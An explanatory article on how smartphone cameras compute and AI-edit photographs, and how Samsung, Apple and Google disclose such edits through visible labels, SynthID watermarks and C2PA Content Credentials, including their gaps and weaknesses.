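# Disclosure of AI-altered photographs: what cameras and platforms label, and what they leave unlabelled

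## How a phone makes and alters a photograph, and how a change can be disclosed

Disclosure of AI-altered photographs means telling viewers that AI has changed a picture, and how. It mainly concerns phones, because people now take most of their photographs with them and because a phone can alter a picture at two points. After the owner presses the shutter, the camera automatically processes the image before it saves the file. The owner may then use an editing tool to remove a passer-by or widen the frame. Phone makers usually disclose AI editing, but they handle the automatic processing in different ways, and people disagree about whether it needs disclosing.

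### From light to file

*Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of a typical phone sensor as about 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 in many professional cameras, and estimates that the phone's small aperture gathers roughly a hundred times less light. The phone compensates with about a hundred times the computing power. It uses computational photography, which means calculating one picture from sensor data, often from several exposures.

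The sensor is a grid of points that turn light into electrical charge. The charge does not indicate the light's colour, so the manufacturer covers the points with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and each point records the brightness of only one colour. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then corrects the readings in milliseconds. It subtracts the faint reading the sensor gives even in total darkness, brightens the corners, where less light arrives, and estimates the missing values of dead points from their neighbours.

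A finished picture needs a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, but the sensor measures only one of them. Demosaicing calculates the missing two from nearby points, giving more weight to similar neighbours so that edges stay sharp. A 12-megapixel sensor supplies 12 million measurements for a picture of 36 million colour values, and the chip estimates the other 24 million. Delbracio and colleagues joke in a footnote that a naive consumer may be shocked to learn that two thirds of the image is "made up". Digital cameras worked this way long before they used AI. The estimates stay close to real neighbouring measurements, which is a good reason not to class them with an invented face.

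Most phones also combine several frames. While the camera app is open, the phone stores frames in a short buffer, and pressing the shutter sends the recent ones for processing. HDR+, the method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, uses two to eight frames, underexposed to limit motion blur and protect bright areas. It takes a frame close to the press as its reference, aligns the others with it, and merges them tile by tile, working on raw sensor data before demosaicing. It blends tiles if sensor noise would explain their differences, but falls back on the reference where they differ by much more, perhaps because a child moved. In a perfectly still scene, averaging *n* frames cuts noise by a factor of √*n*, so four frames halve it.

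White balance then removes the colour cast of the lighting. Noise reduction smooths out the remaining speckle but can smear fine detail, and sharpening strengthens edges. Tone mapping reduces the sensor's 1,024 or more levels of brightness to the 256 that an ordinary file holds for each colour. The colours also depend on taste. According to Delbracio and colleagues, manufacturers have "golden eye" experts tune them, and cameras for Asia and South America often have a slightly more vivid look than those for Europe and North America. Finally, the phone compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG, and stores the time, place and exposure settings with it. The whole chain can have more than a dozen steps, according to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025).

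### Where trained models enter

Conventional signal processing can do everything described so far, but manufacturers increasingly use neural networks for parts of it. *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test of deepfake detectors on a million smartphone photographs, distinguishes two generations of phones. Those from 2018 to 2020 were the first with neural processing on by default, and they mostly did classical multi-frame noise reduction. Current flagships also synthesise texture.

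Whether such a network invents detail depends on what its developers trained it to do. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the loss, the score that training tries to reduce. A reconstruction loss measures how far the output departs from the true picture, and a network trained on it tends to return a blur where detail is missing. Perceptual and generative losses favour output that looks like a sharp photograph, so a network trained on them will add plausible detail whether or not the sensor recorded any.

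Such networks usually run near the end of the chain, in digital zoom and low-light enhancement. Masud and colleagues, from Samsung and the University of Toronto, show a distant licence plate on which AI zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and made an 8 look like a B. In an enlarged face, it changed the gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth. Low-light enhancement made a dark scene more attractive but left its QR code unreadable. The researchers consider most invented detail in current cameras benign, because it makes edges and textures crisper without changing the meaning. Their zoom experiments use published research models, not a phone's own software, so they don't measure how often a phone on sale makes such errors.

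Some ordinary phone cameras now use generative models. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes a long-range zoom on the Pro phones that uses a diffusion model, the first the company has run in its camera app.

### Tools that the owner opens

Diffusion models also power many of the editing tools that owners choose to use. In its June announcement of new photo tools, Apple (2026) describes three that generate content. Clean Up removes an unwanted object and fills the gap. Extend adds to the picture beyond its original borders, for instance to straighten a horizon without cropping. Spatial Reframing shifts the viewpoint, as if the photographer had stood somewhere else, and generates whatever the shift exposes. On a Pixel 10, the owner can also edit a picture in Google Photos by describing the change in words, such as removing reflections from a window or adding clouds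 to the sky.

Much of this is inpainting, which means generating new content inside a chosen region of a photograph. The software takes the photograph and a mask that marks the region, then produces pixels to match the surroundings. The file usually doesn't contain the real background behind a removed person, so the software can't recover it. *View-consistent Object Removal in Radiance Fields* (2024) explains that many current methods include a random element, so they can fill the same gap in several different but plausible ways.

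A diffusion model learns by removing noise that its developers have added to training pictures. To make an image, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by an input such as a text request, a blurred photograph or the area around a gap. The finished image fits the input and resembles the training pictures, but it may not match what was in front of the lens. *CLIPAway* (2024) reports that when diffusion models are used to remove an object, they often put something new in the gap instead of leaving it empty.

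### Two questions about any change

These operations can be sorted by whether the owner or the camera started the change, and by whether the change created content that the sensor did not record.

| Who started it | No new content | New content |
|---|---|---|
| The camera, automatically | HDR+ merges several frames to reduce noise | A diffusion model adds detail to a distant subject during zoom |
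| The owner, on purpose | The owner crops or brightens a picture | Clean Up removes a passer-by and generates the background |

Zoom that automatically uses a model to add detail is the awkward case, because the owner chose to zoom in but did not choose to have part of the picture generated, and may not know that it was.

Some operations don't fit the table well. Demosaicing fills in values that the sensor never measured, but most people would hesitate to call those values new content. Auto Best Take, a Pixel feature for group photographs, can automatically blend several frames so that everyone looks their best. The sensor recorded each expression, but perhaps never all of them at the same moment.

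### Labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a few words or an icon on or beside the picture. Anyone who can see the picture can read it, but it has room for very little, typically just the fact that AI was involved. Cropping can cut it off, and Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, regard visible watermarks as ineffective now that deep learning can remove them. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reported that Google would let users remove the visible mark from its own AI content but would keep the invisible one.

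Signed metadata can hold far more. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the pixels. Photographs have long carried it in formats such as Exif, but anyone can rewrite an ordinary Exif entry. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that makes such tampering detectable. Metadata in this form is called Content Credentials, and it records a file's provenance, meaning where the file came from and what happened to it.

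To create the credentials, a camera or editing program writes a manifest, a list of statements about how the picture began, what edits followed and which earlier files went into it. It also computes a hash, a short string that changes if the file's content changes, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with suitable software can check whether the picture and the statements still match the signature. Each edit can carry a digital source type, a code from a list kept by the news-industry body IPTC (2024). The list has separate codes for merging frames in the camera and for editing with generative AI.

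A valid signature shows who signed the statements and that the statements have not changed since, but not whether they are true. For example, C2PA's guidance says a viewer may have "only the Signer's good word" that a location came from a GPS receiver. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), also warns against treating validated provenance as proof that the content is true.

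Viewers need an app that displays the credentials. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google Messages on Android now does so. The user presses on a picture, taps "Info" and looks for "How this was made". A picture without credentials has no such history to show, so the user cannot tell from this check whether it is real. Credentials are also easily lost, because many platforms drop the metadata, often by accident, when they resize or re-encode pictures.

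An invisible watermark avoids that weakness because it sits in the pixels. Google's version, SynthID, uses one neural network, the encoder, to change a picture slightly and another, the decoder, to look for the resulting pattern later. Training reduces the decoder's errors on marked and unmarked pictures while keeping the visible difference between the original and the marked copy within a set limit. The training also uses altered copies, so that the mark survives everyday changes such as compression, cropping and filters. A more visible mark would be sturdier and could hold more data, but it would spoil the picture. In practice a watermark may hold only an identifier that points to a fuller record elsewhere.

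Only software with the right decoder can read a SynthID watermark. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, after an early version for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reported that Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and that the site also recognises marked media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. A positive result does not distinguish a wholly generated image from one edited with AI, so a holiday photo with one lamp post removed can get the same result as an entirely invented scene.

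Watermarks can also fail under deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make removal and forgery difficult. Public detectors make removal easier, because an attacker can keep adjusting a picture and checking it until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues wanted companies to add extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening their detectors to the public.

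They also recommend using watermarks and signed metadata together. If a platform strips the metadata, software can read an identifier from the watermark and use it to find a stored copy. This works only if someone saved a copy and the watermark is still readable.

### Four views on what to disclose

Some people think phone makers should label generative edits but not routine processing. Apple follows this view in part by adding a hidden SynthID mark to photographs that owners adjust with its AI tools. Others want every photograph, edited or not, to carry a record of how it was made, and Google built Content Credentials into the Pixel 10 camera app for this reason. A third group would rather give photographers a way to prove what the sensor recorded. In September, Apple (2026) announced one such method with the iPhone 18 Pro, called Apple Reference Image, an opt-in signed picture that the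 company likens to a digital negative, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). Sceptics say that no firm line separates a processed photograph from an altered one, because every digital photograph is already the product of calculation.

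## The case for labelling only generative edits: Samsung and Apple

Samsung and Apple mark pictures that owners change with the phone's generative tools. They don't put those marks on pictures that the owner has only cropped or brightened, or on the results of the camera's automatic processing. Supporters of this rule have to show that generative edits need a label and that the other changes don't.

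### Why single out generative edits

A viewer mostly wants to know who and what was in front of the camera, and generative tools can change both. Removing someone from a group photograph falsifies the record of who was there, while reducing its noise does not. *TechRadar*'s *iOS 27's Spatial Reframing tool hallucinates a complete stranger in photo* describes an accidental case, in which a user shifted the viewpoint of a picture and Apple's software added a man who had never been there. Automatic processing can mislead too, as it did with the altered licence plate, but Masud and colleagues consider most of the detail that cameras invent harmless.

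Labels for generative edits should also rarely be wrong, because the editing app can record when the owner uses its generative tools. Software that looks for signs of AI in the pixels can only estimate whether AI was used, and will sometimes wrongly flag an honest photographer's picture. But a camera app can record its use of generative zoom just as reliably, so this argument supports labelling some automatic processing too.

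The main reason to label only generative edits is that labelling automatic processing as well would put a label on nearly every picture. Viewers learn something from an AI label that appears on one picture in fifty, but if it appeared on all fifty they would learn nothing and would probably stop looking at it, as people do with cookie notices. This is a good argument against putting visible words on every photograph, but a weaker one against metadata, which can be stored in every file without bothering anyone.

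### Samsung's label and edit history

Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, launched in January 2025, were the first Android phones to embed Content Credentials, according to Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025). Samsung named five features whose output might receive them: Generative Edit, which can remove or move an object and fill the gap; Sketch to Image; Portrait Studio; Drawing Assist; and the keyboard's AI stickers.

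When an owner uses one of the editing tools, the phone displays a message that it is adding a watermark and credentials. The watermark is a block of text at the bottom left of the picture that reads "AI-generated content". Samsung had already used this label on the Galaxy S24. Android Authority called the two versions identical, whereas PetaPixel's *Samsung's Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It's AI's Fault* called the new one significantly larger. To see the credentials, the owner opens the picture's information in Samsung's Gallery app and taps a "cr" button to bring up a history of the AI edits. A Samsung representative told PetaPixel that this history was the new part.

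The label depends on the tool, and even a slight correction can trigger it. *PetaPixel* used Samsung's AI tool to remove lens flare (stray light from a bright sun) from a photograph of a tree, and the phone added both the visible text and the credentials. It did the same to a pencil-style portrait made with the AI sketch tool. Someone who sees only the words "AI-generated content" can't tell a tidied photograph from an invented one. The edit history is more useful because it names the tool, but a viewer who knows that someone used Generative Edit still doesn't know what they removed.

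The first version also had practical weaknesses. Android Authority found that the official Content Credentials website could not yet verify Samsung's certificate, the digital document that ties a signature to the company. Most apps did not recognise the credentials, and anyone could remove them with a common metadata tool such as ExifTool.

In August 2025, Farooqui (2025) reported on the news site SamMobile that Samsung was extending the feature to all its phones and tablets with Android 15 and One UI 7, Samsung's version of Android. The devices needed only an update to the Gallery app. Their edit history shows the device used, the time of the edits and the AI tools that made them. Because this kind of disclosure happens in the editing app, Samsung could add it to phones that people already owned, without new camera hardware.

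The Galaxy S26, which Samsung (2026) announced in February, allows much larger changes. Owners can now describe an edit in their own words. Samsung's examples include turning day into night, restoring the missing bite of a cake and changing a person's outfit to get rid of a spill. Owners can make several edits in a row, reviewing or undoing each one. Samsung also extended its AI image processing to the front camera, where it is meant to give selfies more natural skin tones and finer detail. That processing is automatic, so a rule that covers only edits doesn't apply to it.

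It is unclear whether any Samsung phone now signs ordinary photographs. The main text of the S26 announcement doesn't mention Content Credentials. The best direct evidence is older and comes from an unedited photograph PetaPixel took with an S25 Ultra, which had no C2PA data in its file.

### The limits on Apple's tools

Apple also restricts what its editing tools can do. The Photos app in iOS 27, the iPhone software released in September 2026, has three of these tools: Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing.

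The original Clean Up worked best on small objects with simple surroundings. The new version can reconstruct more of the background. MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App* lists Fast, High Quality and Auto settings, with Auto letting the app choose. Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* recommends Fast for jobs such as hiding the wiring on street lights, and High Quality for removing a crowd from the background of a selfie.

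Extend works only once on a photograph and enlarges it by at most 25 per cent. Jon McCormack, who leads Apple's camera and photos software, said the figure came from internal testing, according to Gadget Hacks. The one-use limit stops the picture from moving further from the original, since a second extension would build on scenery generated by the first.

Reports differ on what the 25 per cent measures. TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* describes it as extra image area, in which case at most a fifth of the finished picture is generated. Gadget Hacks describes it as a cap on each side. If that means each of the four edges separately, a fully extended picture is 1.5 times as wide and as tall as the original, so it has 2.25 times the area and more than half of it is generated.

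Spatial Reframing estimates the depth of a scene from a single picture. As the viewpoint shifts, near objects move further across the frame than distant ones and uncover parts of the background. Della Huff, a product marketing manager for Apple's camera and photos, said in an interview reported by 9to5Mac that the tool generates new content only where the perspective has shifted.

In all three tools, Apple tries to protect the main subject. According to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, the Photos app generates pixels only in the background and doesn't change the main subject's face. Clean Up won't remove the main subject. Huff describes the aim as preserving "the integrity of the moment".

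These limits rule out some serious deceptions, such as changing the main subject's expression. They protect the background less, and the stranger in the reframed photograph appeared despite them. A background detail such as a bystander, a road sign or a bottle on a table may be what matters in a photograph.

Apple also allows more in its separate Image Playground app, which used to make only cartoon-like pictures but can make photorealistic ones in iOS 27. Techyes' *Apple ai photo editing tools ios27 wwdc 2026 deepfakes* (2026) describes an Apple demonstration in which the app took a real photograph of a woman, put a birthday cake in her hands and replaced the entire background. Viewers depend on the mark to recognise pictures like that as altered.

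### Which Apple edits carry a mark

Before iOS 27, Apple added a label to the metadata of pictures that owners had edited with Clean Up or made in Image Playground, though Techyes reports that it used its own system. In June 2026, Apple promised to put a SynthID watermark on photographs adjusted with Apple Intelligence, its name for its AI features. McCormack described the scope just as broadly, telling an interviewer that "anything that is generative coming out of Apple" would have the mark.

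By September, Apple had narrowed its promise, writing in a footnote to the iPhone 18 Pro announcement that SynthID would come later in the year to "most edited images, depending on the edits applied" (Apple, 2026).

*iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (Chawake, 2026) reported the update's release on 27 October. Apple published a support page on 5 November that names five tools, listed in KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos*: Clean Up, Extend, Spatial Reframing, Image Playground and Image Wand, which turns sketches into pictures. Matching updates brought the watermark to iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

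WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) reports that every extended or reframed photograph gets the watermark, but that Clean Up adds it only after larger changes, leaving small retouches unmarked. In the Swedish help page *Skapa originalbilder med Image Playground på datorn*, Apple says only that "most" images made or edited with its AI tools contain the mark.

Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, might be too small for SynthID to label and detect. Apple may leave minor retouching unlabelled because it met the same technical limit, or because it decided that such edits don't need a label.

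The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Removing a wedding ring changes very few pixels but may change what a viewer concludes. Extending a clear sky misleads hardly anyone, even though it changes many more. Samsung avoids this problem by labelling a picture whenever the owner uses a listed tool, but this puts the same label on a photograph that has lost only some lens flare.

The two companies' labels also reach different viewers. Anyone who looks at a Samsung picture can read the label, unless someone has cropped it off. Apple's watermark is invisible, and WinFuture notes that the Photos app has no tool to read it. KBY Technologies cites a *Macworld* test that found a label in the Info section of an edited photograph, but that label may come from the metadata. To check the watermark itself, a viewer has to sign in to Google's detector site and upload the picture, which few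 people will do unless they already suspect it was altered.

Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026) tried the detector on two pictures. The detector found the watermark in one that had been enlarged with Extend and found none in one without AI changes. This confirms that the system works in a simple case, but two pictures are too few to show how often it fails. McCormack said the watermark survives resizing, conversion to another format and screenshots, but according to KBY Technologies, Apple's support page says only that the mark can help identify AI changes and doesn't describe how well it lasts.

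### PetaPixel's objection

PetaPixel, a photography news site, argues that Samsung has the scheme backward. It says people really want to know when a picture is real, even if they say they want to know when one is fake. Proving that a picture is fake is hard, whereas a camera can sign a real one as it takes it. Content Credentials were originally meant to identify real pictures too. PetaPixel puts part of the blame on the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, for shifting its marketing towards identifying AI images.

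The objection is strongest when someone means to deceive. Suppose a forger removes a person from a photograph with Generative Edit, crops off the label and strips the metadata. If phones mark only AI edits, the forgery looks like any ordinary photograph. If every genuine photograph had a signature and viewers distrusted pictures without one, stripping the data would make the forgery look suspicious. The forger would have to fake a valid signature, which is much harder than deleting one.

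Samsung's defenders can reply that most people who edit pictures are not forgers. Someone who has tidied up a holiday photograph has little reason to strip the label, which stops people who see the picture later from taking it for an exact record. The label is useful even if only one phone adds it, whereas *PetaPixel*'s alternative needs nearly every camera to sign its pictures. Until then, viewers who distrusted unsigned pictures would reject almost every genuine photograph.

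A signature would not settle what counts as real, either, because a phone could add a valid signature to a photograph that its own AI zoom had altered. *PetaPixel* nevertheless calls it "very easy" to prove that a photo is real and unchanged.

The reply works for honest mistakes but doesn't solve the problem of forgers. *PetaPixel* goes too far in claiming that putting credentials only on AI images doesn't meaningfully help anyone, but it is right that a missing label is no evidence of authenticity. Apple's watermark helps a little, because deleting the metadata doesn't remove it, but a forger can still choose an editing program that never adds one. A maker can also use more than one approach, as Apple now does by offering its Reference Image as well.

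### What an unmarked picture may be

An iPhone picture without a watermark may be unedited, or it may have had a small Clean Up retouch. It may also have had a large one before iOS 27.2, since KBY Technologies reports that older edits gain the mark only when the owner edits the picture again with one of the five tools. Or the owner may have edited it in another company's app that adds no SynthID mark. The detector gives the same result in all these cases, that it cannot verify the picture.

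Even if nobody edits a picture, the camera processes it automatically and may add detail, as Samsung's does with pictures of the moon. Neither company's edit labels cover this processing. Viewers may still take the lack of a label as a sign that a picture is genuine, a tendency known as the implied truth effect.

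## The case for recording how every photograph was made: Google's Pixel

If a phone labels only AI edits, viewers can't tell how an unlabelled picture was made. Google wants those pictures to carry a record too. Its Pixel 10 phones, launched in 2025, attach Content Credentials to each photograph as the camera saves it, and the Google Photos app adds to the record when the owner edits the photograph.

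Writing for Google in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) reject the usual division of pictures into "AI" and "not AI". They argue that labelling only synthetic pictures produces the implied truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe that unlabelled pictures are real. They would rather divide media into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without it.

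Under this division, an AI-generated scene with a valid record counts as media with proof, while a genuine photograph from a ten-year-old phone does not. Google's *Determining trustworthiness through provenance and context* draws a related distinction between whether AI generated something and whether it is trustworthy.

Before the Pixel 10, Google labelled AI-edited photographs but not ordinary ones. In October 2024 it announced that its Photos app would display the IPTC metadata it was already writing into AI-edited files. According to 9to5Google (2024), the label "Edited using Generative AI" covered Magic Editor, Zoom Enhance and Magic Eraser, which removes objects. "Composite of captured elements" covered Best Take and Add Me, which blend frames taken moments apart without generative AI. IPTC metadata is easy to rewrite, however. With the Pixel 10, Google added signed credentials for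 photographs "with and without AI". It kept the IPTC metadata, as well as the SynthID watermark on pictures edited with its Reimagine tool.

### How a Pixel 10 signs a picture

A digital signature needs a private key to make it and a public key that anyone can use to check it. The Pixel 10 generates both keys inside the Titan M2, a security chip designed to resist attempts to extract the private key. An unknown public key proves little by itself, so a certification authority has to vouch for it by issuing a certificate. Google runs that authority for Pixel Camera.

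Before it issues a certificate, the authority examines a report from the phone's security hardware. The report shows whether the key came from the chip, whether the phone is a genuine device running a certified version of Android, and how recently it received security patches. It also identifies the app that requested the certificate, so an imitation of Pixel Camera can't get one. When the owner takes a picture, Pixel Camera writes the manifest and signs it with the key.

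Each key and certificate signs only one picture. If a phone reused a key, anyone could compare the public keys and link a photograph posted anonymously to one posted under the owner's name. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) illustrates the danger of losing anonymity with a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to pass on footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but her C2PA-enabled production software asked for her name and email address when she installed it.

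Google requires no user account for a certificate, and its certificate authority has a policy of not logging information such as IP addresses. Outsiders can confirm that two pictures have different keys, but they have to trust Google to follow the logging policy. The record itself contains little information about the device. In *C2PA Investigations*, the software developer Tim Bray compared files from several sources and found that the Pixel 10's record names the device only as "Pixel camera", while a sample from a Leica included the camera's serial number.

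An accurate record can become impossible to verify when its certificate expires. In an independent security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe an image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A trusted time-stamp is meant to prevent this by proving that the camera signed the picture while the certificate was still valid.

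Time-stamps usually come from a server, which a phone without a signal can't reach. The Pixel 10 therefore keeps a clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the clock the owner can change. The phone synchronises this secure clock regularly while it is online. Offline, the clock keeps running as long as the phone stays switched on, so a photograph can still get a time-stamp when it is taken.

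Other companies' software must accept that clock for the time-stamp to be useful, and Bray's slides list the Pixel 10's as "untrusted". Golaszewski and colleagues found a more general weakness in C2PA time-stamps. The signed data does not refer to them, so someone can replace one without detection. They report that the Pixel 10 Pro has incorporated some of their suggestions.

The Pixel 10 Pro's signature also doesn't cover the GPS location. The standard allows this so that people can remove the location for privacy. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel picture, an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

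### What Assurance Level 2 guarantees

Google advertises that Pixel Camera has reached Assurance Level 2, the higher of the two levels in C2PA's product certification programme. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the level indicates how confident people can be that the statements a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. For Pixel Camera, that means confidence that the real app made the signature on a real, properly started phone.

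The level doesn't indicate whether the scene was genuine. If someone points a Pixel 10 at a fake picture on a computer screen, the phone will accurately sign the result as a camera capture.

Level 2 also doesn't mean that nobody can defeat the phone's protections. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on an uncompromised app and operating system, and therefore on current security patches. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, presented an AI-generated image that passed validation as an unedited Pixel Camera photograph. C2PA sets a product's maximum level based on its design, but the certificate on a particular phone can have a lower level. Golaszewski and colleagues add that the programme relies largely on makers' own reports and doesn't examine how the products work or inspect their source code.

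Level 2 is still worth having, because it makes a false record much harder to produce than a false Exif entry. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a friend's holiday picture has been edited. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence, where a forger has more reason to make the effort.

### What the owner sees

To read the record, the owner opens a picture in Google Photos on a phone, taps "More" and then "About", and scrolls down to "How this was made". Google's help page lists four kinds of line that can appear there, along with the name of each company that signed the information.

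The media composition line gives the picture's origin. For a default Pixel 10 shot, it reads "Media captured with a camera". If a generative tool such as Magic Eraser has created new pixels, the app adds "Edited with AI tools". Cropping or rotating produces "Edited with non-AI tools". The remaining label, "May have been edited by AI tools", is for edits made in other companies' apps that kept a record but didn't indicate whether AI was involved.

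A reviewer tested these labels on a Pixel 10 Pro for Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025). Panoramas had an extra note that the phone had combined multiple images. Portraits and long exposures came out of the camera with the label for non-AI editing, and photos taken with the phone's generative long-range zoom had the AI label even though the owner hadn't opened an editing tool.

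In the reviewer's test, an Add Me picture also got the non-AI editing line in Google's newer summary, the same line as a cropped photograph. Add Me combines two shots so that the person who took the first can appear in the group, so the people in the finished picture may never have stood together. Google's 2024 wording, "Composite of captured elements", at least hinted at this.

### One picture, step by step

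Suppose someone with a Pixel 10 photographs a friend on a beach, crops the picture, and then removes a litter bin with Magic Eraser. When they take the photo, the camera app signs a manifest that includes a digital source type. Bray found that Pixel 10 files without generative AI had the code for computational capture.

The crop changes the image data, so the camera's signature no longer matches the picture, and Google Photos has to sign an updated record. According to C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026), the new manifest usually begins with an "opened" action that points to the previous version as its parent, and then lists the edits. The beach picture's history now includes both its capture by the camera and the crop.

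Magic Eraser adds another entry. Bray found the source type for a composite that includes AI-generated material in a Pixel 10 file edited with this tool. The table compares what Google Photos displays at each stage with what it would display if the friend's picture had come from an older phone that didn't attach credentials.

| Stage | Pixel 10 picture | Older picture without credentials |
|---|---|---|
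| As taken | "Media captured with a camera" | No credentials |
| After the crop | Adds "Edited with non-AI tools" | Still no credentials |
| After Magic Eraser | Adds "Edited with AI tools" | New credentials with "Edited with AI tools" |

Google's help page doesn't explain these rules, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. If the app cropped a signed picture without updating its credentials, the next app to check them would report an error, and an innocent owner would look like a forger. An unsigned picture has no signature to break, and recording that someone cropped it would tell viewers very little, since they still wouldn't know where it came from. An AI edit is worth recording even on an unsigned picture, because Google knows for certain that its own software generated part of it.

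Still, a record that starts halfway through can mislead. If someone imported an entirely invented scene without credentials and used AI to erase a small blemish, Google Photos would add "Edited with AI tools". That label would be true, but a viewer might take the rest of the picture for a photograph. For pictures that arrive without credentials, Google still follows the practice that Lynch and Hanna criticise and labels only the AI edits.

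### What a fuller record could contain

C2PA's white paper describes a much more detailed record than Google Photos shows. The record of each action can include the time and the software's name and version. For an AI edit, the maker can attach a separate AI disclosure, which must state the type of model and can also state the model's name and how closely a person guided it.

The record can also show where the change is. C2PA calls this a region of interest, and gives the example of an editor using AI to remove a tree from the background of a photograph. The manifest specifies a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, starting 320 pixels from the left edge and 85 from the top. A display app could draw that rectangle over the picture. In a 12-megapixel photograph it would cover a little over 1 per cent of the area, so viewers would see at once that the AI edit had left nearly all of the picture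 unchanged. The example also includes a written description identifying the missing object as a tree.

Recording which region of a photograph was edited would answer the complaint that an AI label doesn't show whether the photograph was tidied or invented. This should be practical for object removal, because inpainting software already works from a mask. C2PA recommends recording the region whenever the tool can supply it, but lets makers leave it out because some tools don't work within clear boundaries.

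A manifest can even store the owner's instructions to the model. A viewer would learn far more from a request such as "remove the cars in the background" than from "Edited with AI tools", but almost nothing from "make it better", another of Google's examples. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information and that software should get consent before including them. Descriptions of removed objects raise the same privacy problem. Someone who erases a former partner from a family photograph may accept a record of the edit, but not one that names the person.

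All of this is guidance, so C2PA doesn't require Google to follow it. Some editing software does keep detailed records, though. When Bray edited a picture in Adobe's Lightroom, the picture's manifest listed the crop and the adjustments to exposure and sharpness, with a numerical value for each.

The best defence of Google's short summary is that few people want to read such a list. The *Android Authority* reviewer faced more than 300 lines of metadata when comparing versions of a picture. But Google could keep the four lines and let viewers tap on one to see which tool was used and which area it changed. Samsung's edit history already names the tool. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that provenance works best when people can inspect and challenge its claims instead of seeing only a badge. A signed map of the changed area would give them something specific to inspect.

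### Coverage and the Pixel 11

At launch, Pixel Camera signed only JPEG photographs, not the raw files that many serious photographers edit from. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google announced credentials for videos from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026).

The Pixel 11, which followed in August, made a smaller change. Its camera app lists Content Credentials in the general settings and explains that the phone adds them to photos and videos, as reported in TecStudio's *Pixel Camera 11.3 chega a celulares Pixel antigos com controles redesenhados* (2026). As with the Pixel 10, owners can't turn them off, but they can now learn about this from the app itself.

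Google began sending the new app to older Pixels in early December, according to *Google has started rolling out the Pixel Camera 11 update* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026). In 2025 the *Android Authority* reviewer found no credentials in pictures from the Pixel 9 and earlier models. It is unclear whether older Pixels with the new app will add credentials to still photographs.

Letting owners turn the feature off would weaken the scheme, because a missing record on a Pixel picture could then simply mean that the owner had done so. Some owners will dislike having no choice, but compulsory signing is easier to defend when each picture has its own certificate, since the signatures don't link one picture to another.

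Reading credentials is harder than creating them. Google Photos doesn't display them on the web, and it can't read those that an app has stored separately from the picture. The help page lists support for versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard, but the standard had reached version 2.4 by April 2026.

### Hidden, removable and written by the maker

A viewer has to go through two menus to find the summary, and the version in Google Messages that Sood described is no more prominent, so most people will never look. Google can fairly reply that viewers would soon ignore a notice on every photograph, and that a record out of sight is still useful because picture editors can check it before publication and platforms can read it automatically. That is a good reason to leave notices off routine photographs, but it doesn't explain why Google Photos gives an AI edit no more prominence than a crop.

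The credentials are also as easy to delete as Samsung's. The *Android Authority* reviewer removed them but left the date and camera details in place, and neither Google Photos nor the Content Credentials website then showed any sign of the AI edit. Forging a record was harder, because both services flagged the mismatch when the reviewer moved credentials from one picture to another.

The reviewer suggests that if a file's Exif data lists a Pixel 10 but the file has no credentials, someone has probably removed them or faked the Exif data. This inference is reasonable for a file straight from the phone, but not for most pictures online, because platforms often strip credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of provenance "when present and silent when absent". Google backs up the record of some edits with a SynthID watermark, but an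 unedited photograph that loses its credentials has no such backup.

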